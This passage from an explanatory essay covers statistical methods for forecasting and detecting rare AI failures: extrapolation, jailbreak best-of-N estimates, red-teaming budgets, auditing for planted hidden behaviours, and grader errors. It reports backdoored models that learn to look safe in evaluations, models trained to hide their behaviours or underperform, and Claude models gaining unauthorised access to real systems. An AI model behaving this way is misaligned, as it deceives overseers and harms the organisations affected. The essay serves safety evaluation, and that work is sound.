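The occupancy term can only lower the forecast. It appears when real use contains a rare kind of input that the test set lacks. Suppose the assistant behaves as in the table, except that one task in 10,000 involves checking passwords and the assistant inserts a flaw in half of those. There is a 90% chance that 1,000 test tasks include no password tasks. If they include none, the company forecasts a worst probability of 1.7% among 100,000 uses, and about 0.13 flaws in total. But about ten of those uses will involve passwords, so the worst probability is 50% and customers receive about five flaws.

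A better curve would not help because, as in the two-model argument, the scores on ordinary tasks are the same with or without the password habit. No forecast based only on those tasks can predict it. If the test set included a password task, its score would be far above the others and distort the line, but by then the company would have found the habit anyway.

Forecasts can be too low even when no one has planted a trigger. Schwarzer and Niekum took real prompts marked as toxic from the WildChat collection and scored each by the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one set of prompts, chosen to illustrate a large error, it was too low by 1.8 orders of magnitude after an extrapolation of only about eightfold. Forecasts in the original experiments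 may have been generally cautious partly because all 100,000 prompts for each substance came from a single instruction to a single model, and so were less varied than real traffic.

### Training a model to be predictable

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecasting method. During fine-tuning, they repeatedly split a large set of inputs at random into a small part that represents testing and a large part that represents real use. They use the small part to forecast the highest scores in the large part, then adjust the model's weights to reduce the forecast's error.

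A model could also become predictable by failing on every input. In a trial with one fixed split and no safeguard against this, the forecast error fell, but the highest probability of failure on new inputs rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The standard training therefore uses an input's contribution to an adjustment only if that contribution would lower the input's risk score.

In the first main experiment, the system prompt of a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, contained a password and an instruction never to reveal it. Most prompts were moderately persuasive attempts to extract the password. About one in 300 was a much stronger attack optimised against the model, so a test set of 44 prompts usually contained none and a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. The training reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. Training the model only to leak less, or correcting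 the forecast afterwards with a fitted formula, reduced it by less than a factor of six. Both the training and the leak-only version cut the highest leak probability by about 40 orders of magnitude.

The second experiment used an agent that moves around a grid towards a goal. About 0.15% of the layouts were full of traps, so a test set of 96 layouts rarely included one. The new training reduced the squared error 14-fold, no better than the 15-fold reduction from training the agent to perform well. With a correction fitted afterwards, the reductions were 52-fold for the new training and 26-fold for training the agent to perform well.

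Training on real prompts was harder. In the first attempts on WildChat, both the new training and ordinary safety training ruined the models' replies. A version designed to change the model as little as possible kept the replies normal and reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2, with improvements in 33 of 40 new sets of prompts.

The remedy is seriously limited for hidden triggers, because the training sets contained the rare kind of input and Schwarzer and Niekum tested the forecasts only on new examples of the kinds used in training. A company that could collect password tasks for this training could test the assistant on them directly. The method is more useful for a developer who already knows the dangerous kinds of input and needs many forecasts from small samples. A model might also learn to lower its score without becoming safer, for example by leaking the password later in its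 reply. The researchers checked for this in a 4-billion-parameter model. The original leaked the password in 388 of 8,064 sampled replies, and the trained version leaked it in none.

### Extrapolating from a less safe model

A method called logit path extrapolation works on one request at a time and extrapolates between two models. It needs a less safe variant of the model, in which the failure is common. Before drawing a token, a language model gives every possible token a raw score, called a logit. The method mixes the two models' logits:

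mixed logit = t × original's logit + (1 − t) × variant's logit

The mixture is identical to the original model at t = 1 and to the variant at t = 0. The tester measures how often the mixture fails at values of t where failures are frequent enough to count, fits a straight line to the logarithm of the failure rate, and extends the line to t = 1. If the mixture complied with a harmful request 40% of the time at t = 0.5 and 4% of the time at t = 0.7, the line would give a rate of about 0.13% for the original model.

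The method was tested on Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, and a copy with its tendency to refuse removed. The aim was to find which harmful requests the original would comply with at least once in 100,000 attempts, among those it had refused 100 times out of 100. Extrapolation separated these requests from the rest as well as plain sampling did with up to 30 times as many outputs. However, the test measures how well a method ranks the requests, so this result does not show that the estimated rates were accurate. Extrapolation also beat a basic form of importance sampling that drew every sample from the altered copy, without the blending and tuning that Angell and colleagues used. The straight line is a pattern observed in one pair of models, and the method's developers warn that it may not hold elsewhere.

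One reader objected that the variant may fail in a different way from the original. Suppose the original calls its user a numbskull once in a million replies and a buffoon once in 100,000, while the variant says "numbskull" constantly and "buffoon" almost never. Mixing in the variant makes only "numbskull" more common, so the extrapolated rate of insults is one in a million, when the true rate is eleven times that. Removing the coding assistant's refusals might likewise not reveal deliberately weak code, since the assistant never refuses to write code.

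The reader suggested limiting how far the mixture can raise any token's probability above the original's. If those limits multiply to K over a whole reply, no outcome can be more than K times as likely as it is under the original. So if the mixture fails 10% of the time, the original must fail at a rate of at least 0.1/K. But deciding whether to release a model requires an upper bound on its failure rate, and this is a lower bound. The limits also have to be strict, because allowing a doubling at each of 100 tokens makes K about 10³⁰.

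### Predicting the thousandth attempt

An attacker who fails once can try again. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, predict what share of harmful requests will succeed at least once in N attempts. Their method, SABER, assumes that the success probability θ varies between requests according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the range from 0 to 1 with two parameters, α and β. The share of requests that still fail after N attempts is the average of (1 − θ)ᴺ. For large N this is approximately

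[Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] · N^(−α)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The parameter α describes how the requests with very low success probabilities are distributed, and it sets how fast resistance wears down. The version that usually worked best starts from the share A that has succeeded within n attempts, and predicts

1 − (1 − A) · (n/N)^α

If 60% of requests succeed within 100 attempts and α is 0.3, the prediction for 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.4 × 0.1^0.3, or about 80%.

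Feng and colleagues tested such forecasts on 159 harmful requests with three attack methods, two models and two graders. Using 100 attempts per request, they predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.7 percentage points. A simpler calculation that treats each request's observed success rate as exact had an error of 12.0 points, because it assumes that a request with no successes in 100 attempts will never succeed. One attack did worse than a rival on a single attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth, so the ranking of attacks can also depend on the number of attempts.

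These failures were far from rare. Between 72% and 100% of the requests succeeded within 1,000 attempts, and the extrapolation covered only a factor of ten. The fitted curve also describes only one set of requests, and Feng and colleagues caution that it may change for a different set.

Using a Beta distribution means assuming that every request eventually succeeds, because N^(−α) shrinks to zero as N grows. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) applied the method to data in which many requests never succeeded in 100 attempts, while others succeeded almost every time. A single Beta distribution could not fit both groups, so the paper added a separate share of requests with a success probability of exactly zero. But 100 failures cannot distinguish a probability of zero from one in 10,000, and the forecast for a very large number of attempts depends on which is true.

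Repeated attempts also give the grader more chances to be wrong. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that repeating unchanged requests had a 100% success rate when the grader checked only for refusal phrases, and 50% with a stricter grader. SABER treats the grader as part of the system under test, so it extrapolates the grader's mistakes along with the model's.

### Which defectors show milder signs?

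These forecasts all assume that the rare failure is continuous with something the tester can already measure. A model meets this condition if its chance of defecting rises gradually, for instance as a task becomes more tempting or looks more like real use. Moderately realistic tests would then produce low but measurable probabilities, and the trend could reveal a risk of failures that no test had triggered. The scattered assistant also meets the condition, but it is equally likely to misbehave on any prompt, so there is little to extrapolate.

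The concentrated assistant and the one with the password habit do not meet the condition unless their triggers also slightly raise the chance of a flaw on related tasks. Random sampling gives almost any output a tiny probability, but this helps with forecasting only if the probability is higher on inputs that resemble the trigger.

The worst case for forecasting is a model that misbehaves only when it sees unmistakable signs of real use, because a straight line may fit its scores on all other inputs perfectly. Mixing in a less safe variant would reveal such a model only if the variant misbehaves without those signs, and there is no particular reason to expect that from a copy with its refusals removed.

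## How far does a red-teaming budget go?

Red-teaming replaces random test inputs with a search for inputs that make the model fail. A person, a program or another language model can do the searching, and the budget is usually a limited number of queries. A good search can find a failure thousands of times sooner than random sampling. But if it finds nothing, the company learns little unless it knows how often such a search misses failures that exist.

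### The gain over random sampling

Let h be the search's hit rate, the share of its queries that produce a failure. Its gain over random sampling is the ratio of the two hit rates:

G = h/p

The number of queries for a 95% chance of at least one failure then drops from about 3/p to 3/(Gp). For a failure with p = 10⁻⁶:

| Gain G | Hit rate h | Queries for a 95% chance of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (random sampling) | 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million |
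| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 300 |

The saving from a search can be much smaller than its gain, G, because the search also costs money to prepare and run. If preparing it costs as much as S random tests, and each query costs c times as much as a random test, the total cost is equivalent to S + 3c/(Gp) random tests. With G = 10,000, c = 10 and S = 100,000, the company pays for the equivalent of 103,000 random tests, which is still 29 times cheaper than random sampling.

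The size of the trigger set also limits the gain. If a share s of the search's queries fall in the trigger set and q is constant there, then h = sq and p = εq, so G = s/ε. Since s is at most 1, the gain is at most 1/ε. This limit is 500 for the assistant that inserts flaws into half of its password tasks (ε = 0.002) and 1 for the scattered assistant (ε = 1).

### What a hit or a miss proves

A hit proves that the model can fail, but p cannot be calculated from the hit rate alone. A search that succeeds on 1% of its queries may have a gain of 100 on a failure with p = 10⁻⁴, or a gain of 10,000 on one with p = 10⁻⁶. The company could recover p by reweighting the hits only if it knew how likely each query was both in the search and in ordinary testing, and nobody knows those probabilities for a prompt that a person thought up.

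If none of m queries produces the misbehaviour, the hit rate is probably below 3/m, so p is probably below 3/(Gm). But G here is the gain on a failure that nobody has seen yet. If the search never tries the kind of input that triggers the failure, G is zero and the clean result puts no bound on p.

Another way to interpret a miss uses the search's recall r, the chance that the whole search finds the failure if the model has it. Suppose the company gave the failure a probability π before searching, and the search raises no false alarms. After an unsuccessful search the probability is

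π(1 − r)/(1 − πr)

If there is a 50% chance that the failure exists before red-teaming, finding nothing lowers that chance to 9% when recall is 90%, but only to 39% when recall is 36%. The 9% and 39% don't measure how often the failure would occur.

### Following near misses

A search does better than chance when the result of one query helps to choose the next. A trigger that works like a password gives no such help, and neither does any other set of triggers without a pattern, as Srivastava's result on adaptive testing showed. Most successful searches have used either a score for how close the model came to failing or a related model that fails more often.

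Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, used a related model. They tested agents that had learned by trial and error either to drive a simulated car without hitting a wall or to keep a simulated human body upright. The typical standing agent fell once in 110,000 attempts, too rarely for a program to learn which starting positions were dangerous. Earlier versions of the agent had fallen far more often, so the researchers trained a network on the records of those versions to predict the chance of a fall from any starting position. They then drew a batch of positions at random, ran the finished agent only from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent fell.

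For the standing agents, the median number of attempts before a fall dropped from 110,000 to 33, with a median gain of 3,100-fold. For the driving agents, the median number of attempts before a failure dropped from 1,000 to five, with a median gain of 198-fold. The savings in hours, including the time to train the predictor, were 61-fold for the standing agents and 27-fold for the driving agents. The gains in estimating the failure rate were smaller, at 34-fold and 14-fold, because an estimate needs samples of every kind of failure, not just one.

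The researchers also tried replaying every starting position that had caused a failure in training. They usually needed about 10,000 attempts to make a standing agent fall this way, but they found no failures in one agent, which had learned to cope with all the old positions but still failed from others. A company that retests only the flaws it has already repaired could likewise miss remaining ones.

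Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their method is not enough if the finished agent's failures don't resemble those of its predecessors. Later methods for language models also learn from a related model that fails more often, such as the steered and retrained copies used in importance sampling, and they depend on a similar assumption.

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) studied a system that continued short pieces of fan fiction, with a classifier meant to block any sentence in which a character got hurt. Contractors tried to write injuries that the classifier would let through, and they could see its score for each attempt. One version of their tool also highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements that would lower the score. Contractors took 20 minutes on average to get an injury past the original classifier without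 the highlights and suggestions, and 13 minutes with them.

The researchers then trained the classifier on the failures they had collected, and the times rose to 44 and 26 minutes. Random sampling could not have shown any difference between the classifiers. Of 100,033 ordinary samples, 2,447 contained injuries, and each of the four successive classifiers missed two or three of these.

A few months later, Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* gave a much less favourable account of the same work. The training had not reduced the failure rate on random samples. After about 40 minutes with the tool, one researcher wrote a sentence in which a man's eyes explode and he dies, and the classifier put the chance of an injury at 0.10%, below its cut-off. The contractors' examples had mostly been borderline cases, because their instructions rewarded low scores rather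 than blatant injuries. Redwood Research suspected that much of the improvement came from the classifier learning to recognise the contractors' style. The doubled search time was therefore good evidence only about those contractors using those tactics.

### Following what training changed

Training on the failures a search finds can also make the remaining ones harder to find. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained language models with backdoors that stayed dormant until a trigger appeared. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the backdoors survived standard safety training, including adversarial training. In some cases adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, so they looked safe in evaluations but kept the unsafe behaviour. A more precise trigger lowers ε and leaves fewer near misses to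 guide the next search.

Other researchers have since built small public models of this type, which serve as test cases for detection methods. In Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*, from 2025, Aranguri and McGrath tried a method that needs no trigger, only a copy of the model from before the suspect training. At each token they exaggerate whatever the training changed:

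amplified logit = logit after + α · (logit after − logit before)

This is the mixing formula from logit path extrapolation, with t = 1 + α and the earlier model as the variant. Suppose training raised the probability of some token from one in a billion to one in a million. With α = 1, amplification raises it by roughly another factor of a thousand, to one in a thousand. Amplification does not make a behaviour more likely if it was as likely before the training as after it.

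| Model and behaviour | Ordinary sampling | Amplified sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, trained on data with 5% bad medical advice: harmful reply to an unrelated question | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 |
| OLMo 2 1B, 5% of the way through its last training stage: compliance with a request for something hurtful | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 |
| A backdoored model: its planted phrase, without the trigger | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 |

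In the second case the fully trained model complied once in 100 attempts, so amplification gave early warning of a real change. Many of the replies counted as harmful were rude remarks about a birthday party. The backdoor result is less impressive than a gain of 100 suggests, because the model was already leaking its phrase without the trigger, and 15,000 ordinary samples would probably have caught it. Goodfire notes that a perfect sleeper agent would never leak, but that both models it tried leaked.

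Amplified sampling takes its outputs from an altered model, so a tester who finds misbehaviour this way still has to confirm that the original model can produce something similar. Goodfire also warns that the method overestimates how common a behaviour is. Amplified sampling requires the raw scores of both models, which an outside auditor rarely gets.

Model diffing can also work from outputs alone. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, gave two models the same 1,000 WildChat prompts and had a language model describe how each pair of replies differed, group the descriptions and summarise each group. When one model had been trained on risky financial advice, the method reported that this model gave harmful advice, a difference that applied to 3.4% of new prompts. But this method and a rival one both missed a planted habit of assuming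 that the user is a woman. Few of the prompts gave the model occasion to reveal this assumption, and the model never stated it. Comparing two models makes a difference easier to notice but no more frequent, so a fixed set of 1,000 prompts can miss rare behaviour just as 1,000 random tests can.

An agent that writes its own prompts can search for what triggers a misbehaviour. In a 2026 research update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team built an agent that questions two models for up to ten rounds and reports a difference between them only if it holds up. The team ran it from 50 starting prompts. In one test, they gave a model a secret rule, such as replying in French whenever the prompt mentions an animal. They counted how many of the starting prompts would trigger each rule, which ranged from none to all 50. The agent often identified the odd behaviour but was worse at identifying what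 triggered it. In one published example, the rule applied only to prompts with spelling mistakes, and none of the starting prompts had any. The agent instead reported an unrelated difference in how the models named themselves.

The same agent also failed to find the assumption about women. It did correctly find that the altered model wrote shorter answers with less formatting. Google DeepMind attributes the failure to the altered model, whose side effects were more noticeable than the behaviour it was built to have.

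### A reward for getting closer

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, trains language models as investigators that write prompts to elicit a given behaviour. The usual reward doesn't help when the behaviour is very rare, because almost every prompt scores zero. Schwettmann explains in *Scalable Oversight and Understanding* that the lab therefore uses samples from a separate proposal model to calculate a "propensity bound", a lower limit on how strongly a prompt elicits the behaviour.

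The simplest bound of this kind comes from Jensen's inequality, by which the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. Let Q be a proposal model that writes only replies showing the behaviour. For a prompt x,

log P(behaviour | x) ≥ average over replies y from Q of [log P(y | x) − log Q(y)]

If Q chooses evenly among 1,000 such replies, and the tested model gives each a probability of 10⁻⁹, the bound is 10⁻⁹ × 1,000 = 10⁻⁶. A second prompt might make each reply a hundred times as likely. Sampling the model 1,000 times would probably show no misbehaviour for either prompt, but the investigator can learn from the hundredfold rise in the bound.

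According to 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, which profiles the lab, the investigators found ordinary-sounding prompts that led models to encourage self-harm. The models they tested included versions of Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek. A low bound is not reassuring, because Q may be bad at imitating how the model would fail. A high bound does not show that users are at risk either, since Schwettmann says that these techniques do not reveal how likely the prompts are in real use.

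*WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026), a later catalogue of such findings by members of the same lab, describes more than 1,300 patterns of odd or harmful behaviour in six models with public weights. One of the models answered in Russian when asked a question in English about a lifeboat. Some of the patterns form clusters. For instance, a model's claims to have a body lie close to its denials of being an AI. Clusters help a search because finding one pattern suggests where to look for others.

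The behaviours occur in 1% to nearly 100% of replies to the prompts in the catalogue. These are elicitation probabilities, and the overall rates could be thousands of times lower. Chowdhury and colleagues also found that automated searches exploit gaps in the judge's instructions. For example, an early judge classified advice to put ice on the skin as encouraging self-harm. A search that optimises against a judge will find the judge's mistakes as well as real failures, so a person has to check the hits.

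### Planting failures to measure recall

A company can estimate its search's recall, the share of failures it finds, by planting failures in copies of the model and counting how many the searchers find without being told what to look for. If they find 18 out of 20, the estimated recall is 90%, but the one-sided 95% lower limit is only 72%. If they find all 20, the search could still be missing about one in seven such failures at the same confidence level.

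*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is the largest exercise of this kind. The researchers made copies of Llama 3.3 70B and planted one of 14 behaviours in each copy, such as flattery, a quiet preference for Russia's interests or opposition to AI regulation. Some copies learned the behaviour from example conversations, and others from invented documents describing it. The researchers then trained every copy not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method, which produced 56 models. An agent running Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model, wrote up to 25,000 tokens and then made ten guesses about the planted behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

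With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used a helper model to write varied text openings for the tested model to continue. But nearly all the improvement came from the models trained on documents. On those trained on conversations and given the stronger training against confessing, no tool added more than 2.1 percentage points.

More evidence sometimes lowered the agent's success rate, which fell to 30.9% when it could read summaries of tests by Petri, the tool that provokes misconduct in artificial scenarios. With these summaries, the agent asked roughly a third as many questions of its own and often investigated suspicions that came from the summaries.

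*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an earlier exercise in which an agent found one model's hidden goal in 13% of runs, and in 42% when many agents worked in parallel and pooled their findings. At a 13% success rate, just four independent runs would have a 43% chance of at least one success, so probably either the parallel agents shared blind spots or pooling lost some correct answers. Human teams have had mixed results too. Sheshadri and colleagues cite one game in which three of four teams found a hidden objective, and another in which querying the models was not enough to identify those that deliberately underperformed.

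These recall figures can go straight into the formula for an unsuccessful search, starting from even odds that the model has the failure:

| Search | Recall on planted behaviours | Chance that the failure exists after finding nothing |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, hidden goal | 13% | 47% |
| Pooled agents, hidden goal | 42% | 37% |
| *AuditBench*, hardest models, average over tools | 22% | 44% |
| *AuditBench*, chat only | 35.5% | 39% |
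| *AuditBench*, best tool | 58% | 30% |
| *AuditBench*, best tool on its easiest group of models | 87% | 12% |

A newer investigator than Haiku 4.5 would probably do better. But there are good reasons to expect lower recall on real failures. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow training changes a small, readable part of a network, whereas a problem that emerges from ordinary training may be more diffuse. Planted behaviours are also easier to guess, because the people who plant them choose ones they can describe.

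Search tools can also work better on behaviours planted in one way than in another. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, which used the same 56 models, reports large improvements from a method that isolates the dominant change in the weights, but only on models trained on documents. On models trained on conversations, the method did little better than the baseline.

The biggest gap for this topic is in testing rare behaviours. Most of the planted behaviours appear readily once the subject comes up, and flattery appears almost everywhere. Recall on flattery is therefore very weak evidence of recall on a flaw that occurs once in a million tasks. A company should plant failures with several trigger masses, including very small ones, and measure how quickly recall falls as the trigger mass shrinks.

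### How many kinds of failure are still unseen?

When a test has found some failures, their pattern contains information about the ones it has missed. If most kinds have turned up many times, few common ones are probably left. If many have turned up only once, there are probably more. The Good–Turing estimate makes this exact. Let f₁ be the number of kinds of failure that appeared exactly once in n random tests. The chance that the next test shows a kind nobody has seen is about

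f₁/n

To see why, suppose kind i occurs with probability pᵢ. It appears exactly once in n tests with probability npᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. Summing this over all kinds and dividing by n gives Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹, which is the expected total probability of the kinds still unseen after n − 1 tests.

Suppose the company runs 10,000 tests and sees 40 failures of 12 kinds. Five kinds appeared once and three appeared twice. The estimated chance that the next test reveals a new kind is 5/10,000, or 0.05%, so the company should expect a new kind about once in the next 2,000 tests. The typical error is √(f₁ + 2f₂)/n, where f₁ and f₂ are the numbers of kinds seen once and twice, and n is the number of tests. Here that is 0.03%, so the estimate is rough.

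The method assumes that the tests are independent draws from one distribution and that the grader sorts failures into kinds consistently. Splitting one kind into five variants would inflate f₁. After a run with no failures, the estimate is zero, which is far too optimistic, and the rule of three should replace it. The estimate also measures frequency, not harm. A company that stops testing once the estimate is below one in 10,000 may have missed a hundred different catastrophic failures, each with a probability of one in a million.

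The queries in a directed search are not independent, because each depends on earlier answers, but the company can treat each complete search as one sample. If 50 separate runs find 30 kinds of failure, ten of them in only one run each, the next run should add about 10/50 = 0.2 new kinds. This estimate applies only to more of the same search, and a different method may find failures that this one misses. One *AuditBench* behaviour was to give only praise to people who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent rarely found it using ordinary chat, however often it ran. With a tool that made the tested model write the user's side of the conversation, the agent found it in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another.

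### Dividing the budget

Random tests are slow to find rare failures, but they provide an upper bound on the failure rate and do not depend on anyone's guess about the trigger. Uesato and colleagues suggest running random and directed tests side by side. If the company splits its budget evenly between the two, it never needs more than twice as many tests as it would with random sampling alone.

An even split is not always best. Suppose the company can run 100,000 tests and thinks there is a 30% chance that its search has a gain of 1,000 on the failure it fears, and a 70% chance that the search is useless. The table shows the chance of finding the failure if it exists.

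| Share for search | If p = 10⁻⁵ | If p = 10⁻⁷ | Upper bound on p if the random tests are clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63% | 1% | 0.0030% |
| 1% | 74% | 4% | 0.0030% |
| 10% | 72% | 20% | 0.0033% |
| 50% | 58% | 30% | 0.0060% |
| 100% | 30% | 30% | None |

Spending 10% of the budget on the search barely weakens the bound but makes a big difference for the rarer failure. The search should come first, because any resulting repair would require repeating the random tests.

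The company can use the same numbers to decide when to stop searching. Take the failure with p = 10⁻⁷, which the search would hit on average once in 10,000 queries if it worked. After 10,000 queries without a hit, the chance that the search works on this failure has dropped from 30% to 14%, and after 60,000 it is about 0.1%. By then another 10,000 queries are less likely to find the failure than 10,000 random tests, so the company should switch to random tests or to a different kind of search. In practice nobody knows the hit rate in advance, but the company can estimate it using planted failures. If nearly all the planted failures that the search ever finds turn up in the first 5,000 queries, there is little reason to continue to 50,000.

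## What can checks after release catch, and how do grader errors limit them?

Once the coding assistant is on sale, every use is another sample, drawn from the inputs users actually give it. A company that keeps checking outputs can catch failures that random tests and red-teaming missed. But a grader has to label those outputs, and graders make mistakes. These mistakes also affect tests before release, because a missed failure counts as a pass and a false alarm counts as a failure.

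### One flag in 126

Suppose the assistant defects once in 10,000 outputs, and the grader flags 80% of defections (its recall) and 1% of harmless outputs (its false-positive rate). A million outputs contain 100 defections on average, and the grader flags 80 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless outputs. Only 80 of the 10,079 flagged outputs, or about one in 126, are defections.

With recall r and false-positive rate φ, the share of flags that are real is

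rp / [rp + φ(1 − p)]

Perfect recall would raise the share of flags that are real to only one in 101. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% instead would raise it to about one in 13. For half the flags to be real, the grader could flag no more than about one in 12,500 harmless outputs.

Missed failures weaken a clean run. A test reveals a defection only if one occurs and the grader flags it, which has probability rp, so the rule of three becomes

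p ≤ 3/(rn)

At 80% recall, the upper bound after 1,000 clean tests rises from 0.3% to about 0.38%. *Catching One in Five* (2026) measured a much lower recall, about 20%, for an AI judge that checked transaction agents in a commercial product. With that judge, the bound would be 1.5%.

### Correcting the count

A company that knows its grader's error rates can try to work back from the share of outputs flagged, A, to the true rate. Flags come from real defections and from false alarms, so

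A = rp + φ(1 − p)

and solving for p gives

p = (A − φ)/(r − φ)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978 for medical screening tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it the same way for AI graders. The estimator works well for common failures, but for rare ones it subtracts two almost equal numbers. In the example, A is 1.0079% and φ is 1%, so the estimate of p depends on a difference of 0.0079 percentage points.

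The table shows what happens if the company believes that its false-positive rate is 1% and is slightly wrong.

| Real false-positive rate | Estimate when p is 10% | Estimate when p is 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9% | 9.9% | −0.12% |
| 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.01% |
| 1.1% | 10.1% | 0.14% |

An error of a tenth of a percentage point hardly matters in the middle column, but in the last column it makes the estimate either 14 times too high or negative.

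People could in principle measure φ more precisely, but they would have to label about 1.6 million harmless outputs to reduce the standard error of the estimate to the size of p. Anyone who read that many ordinary outputs would also find about 160 defections, and could estimate p from those without using the grader.

Chance variation in the number of false alarms makes p harder to estimate, even if the company knows φ exactly. Estimating p with a relative standard error of 10% takes a million outputs with a perfect grader and 160 million with this one.

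Correcting the flagged share for grader errors is imprecise at low rates. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of items from different peer reviewers were similar. Compared with reference labels, the model wrongly called 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs similar, a false-positive rate of 3.2%. The paper therefore sets its corrected estimate to zero whenever the flagged share is below 3.2%. That cut-off is itself uncertain, because 3 errors in 94 are compatible with a true false-positive rate anywhere from about 0.7% to 9%.

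In *Catching One in Five*, the judge flagged nothing in one batch, although human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in it. The formula scales up the judge's flags, so when A = 0 it can't give an estimate above zero, even if we know that the judge misses four defects in five.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when its denominator, r − φ, is small, which means the grader separates failures from harmless outputs poorly. The paper also notes that reusing error rates measured on one model's outputs for another model requires assuming that the grader treats both alike. This assumption could fail for a new model that fails in unfamiliar ways, which is when the correction is most needed.

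An alternative called PPI++ starts from the failure rate in a sample labelled by people, then uses the grader's labels on a larger set to reduce the noise. This works well for common failures, but at p = 10⁻⁴, a human-labelled sample of 1,000 outputs has a 90% chance of containing no defections. In that case, the sample shows no relationship between the grader's flags and real defections, and the estimated failure rate is zero.

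### Reading the flagged outputs again

The usual remedy is a second stage, in which people or a more careful grader reread only the flagged outputs. If people read all 10,079 flags and make no mistakes, they confirm 80 defections. Dividing by recall and by the number of outputs gives

80/(0.8 × 1,000,000) = 0.0001

The estimate no longer depends on the false-positive rate. If the company knows the recall exactly, 80 confirmed cases give a relative standard error of about 11%. So the company can estimate a very low rate with a mediocre grader, as long as it can do about ten thousand careful readings.

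A second AI grader can reduce the number of flagged outputs left to read. Suppose it has 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, and its errors are independent of the first grader's. It also flags 72 of the real defections and about 100 of the false alarms, so about 42% of the remaining flags are real. The combined recall falls to 72%. If both graders flag the same harmless outputs, the second stage removes far fewer false alarms.

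Rereading the flagged outputs cannot recover the 20 defections that the first grader missed, because they are among the 989,921 unflagged outputs. That is about one in 49,500, so someone would have to read roughly 150,000 unflagged outputs for a 95% chance of finding even one. For failures this rare, planting known examples is the practical way to measure recall, as it is in red-teaming.

Anthropic ran a two-stage search of this kind on its own transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts had found three of the four cases. That scan relied on an AI agent's search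 and missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. Anthropic found the fourth case in that set, which it came across in August 2026 while gathering material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%. Claude reviewed those and found the same four cases, with no others of similar or worse severity. The first stage made the search practical, since Claude would otherwise have had to review about 52 times as many transcripts. But finding all four known cases is weak evidence of high recall. Even if they were a random sample of all such cases, the 95% lower limit on recall would be only 47%, and Anthropic already knew about these four when it broadened the search.

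### A fluke or a disposition?

After a reader confirms a defection, the company can rerun the input to check whether it would cause another. The scattered assistant described earlier fails on any task with probability 0.001, while the mixed one fails half the time on password tasks. Both have the same overall failure rate, so a single failure is equally likely from either. If the company reruns the failed task ten times, the chance of seeing no failures is 99% for the scattered assistant and 0.1% for the mixed one. Ten clean reruns therefore favour the scattered pattern by about a thousand to one.

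Real elicitation probabilities can take any value, so the answer is usually less clear. Ten clean reruns only put a 95% upper bound of 26% on the chance that this input causes a failure. The company chose the input because the model had failed on it, so the estimate should exclude that original failure. If one of ten reruns fails, the estimated rate is 1/10. Including the original failure would give 2/11, and counting it this way overestimates the rate on average.

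The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) repeatedly ran a security exercise in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access deliberately switched on and the usual safeguards against cyber misuse switched off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. Nine cases rule out a one-off fluke, and the 95% interval for the rate is about 10% to 36% if the runs were independent. At the observed rate, a tester who stopped after three runs would have had about an even chance of seeing nothing wrong. The rate applies to that exercise and those settings, and is little guide to how often the model would overstep in ordinary work.

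Rerunning the grader on the same output can average out its random errors, but if the grader consistently mistakes a harmless pattern for misbehaviour, rerunning it will repeat the mistake.

### Checking a share of live outputs

Grading every output can cost too much, so suppose the company checks a random share f of them. A defection is caught only if the company happens to check that output and the grader recognises it, which has probability fr. The number of defections up to and including the first catch then averages

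1/(fr)

With f = 5% and r = 80%, that is 25.

| Share checked f | Chance of catching a single defection | Chance of catching at least one of ten | Average number up to the first catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4% | 34% | 25 |
| 20% | 16% | 83% | 6.3 |
| 50% | 40% | 99% | 2.5 |
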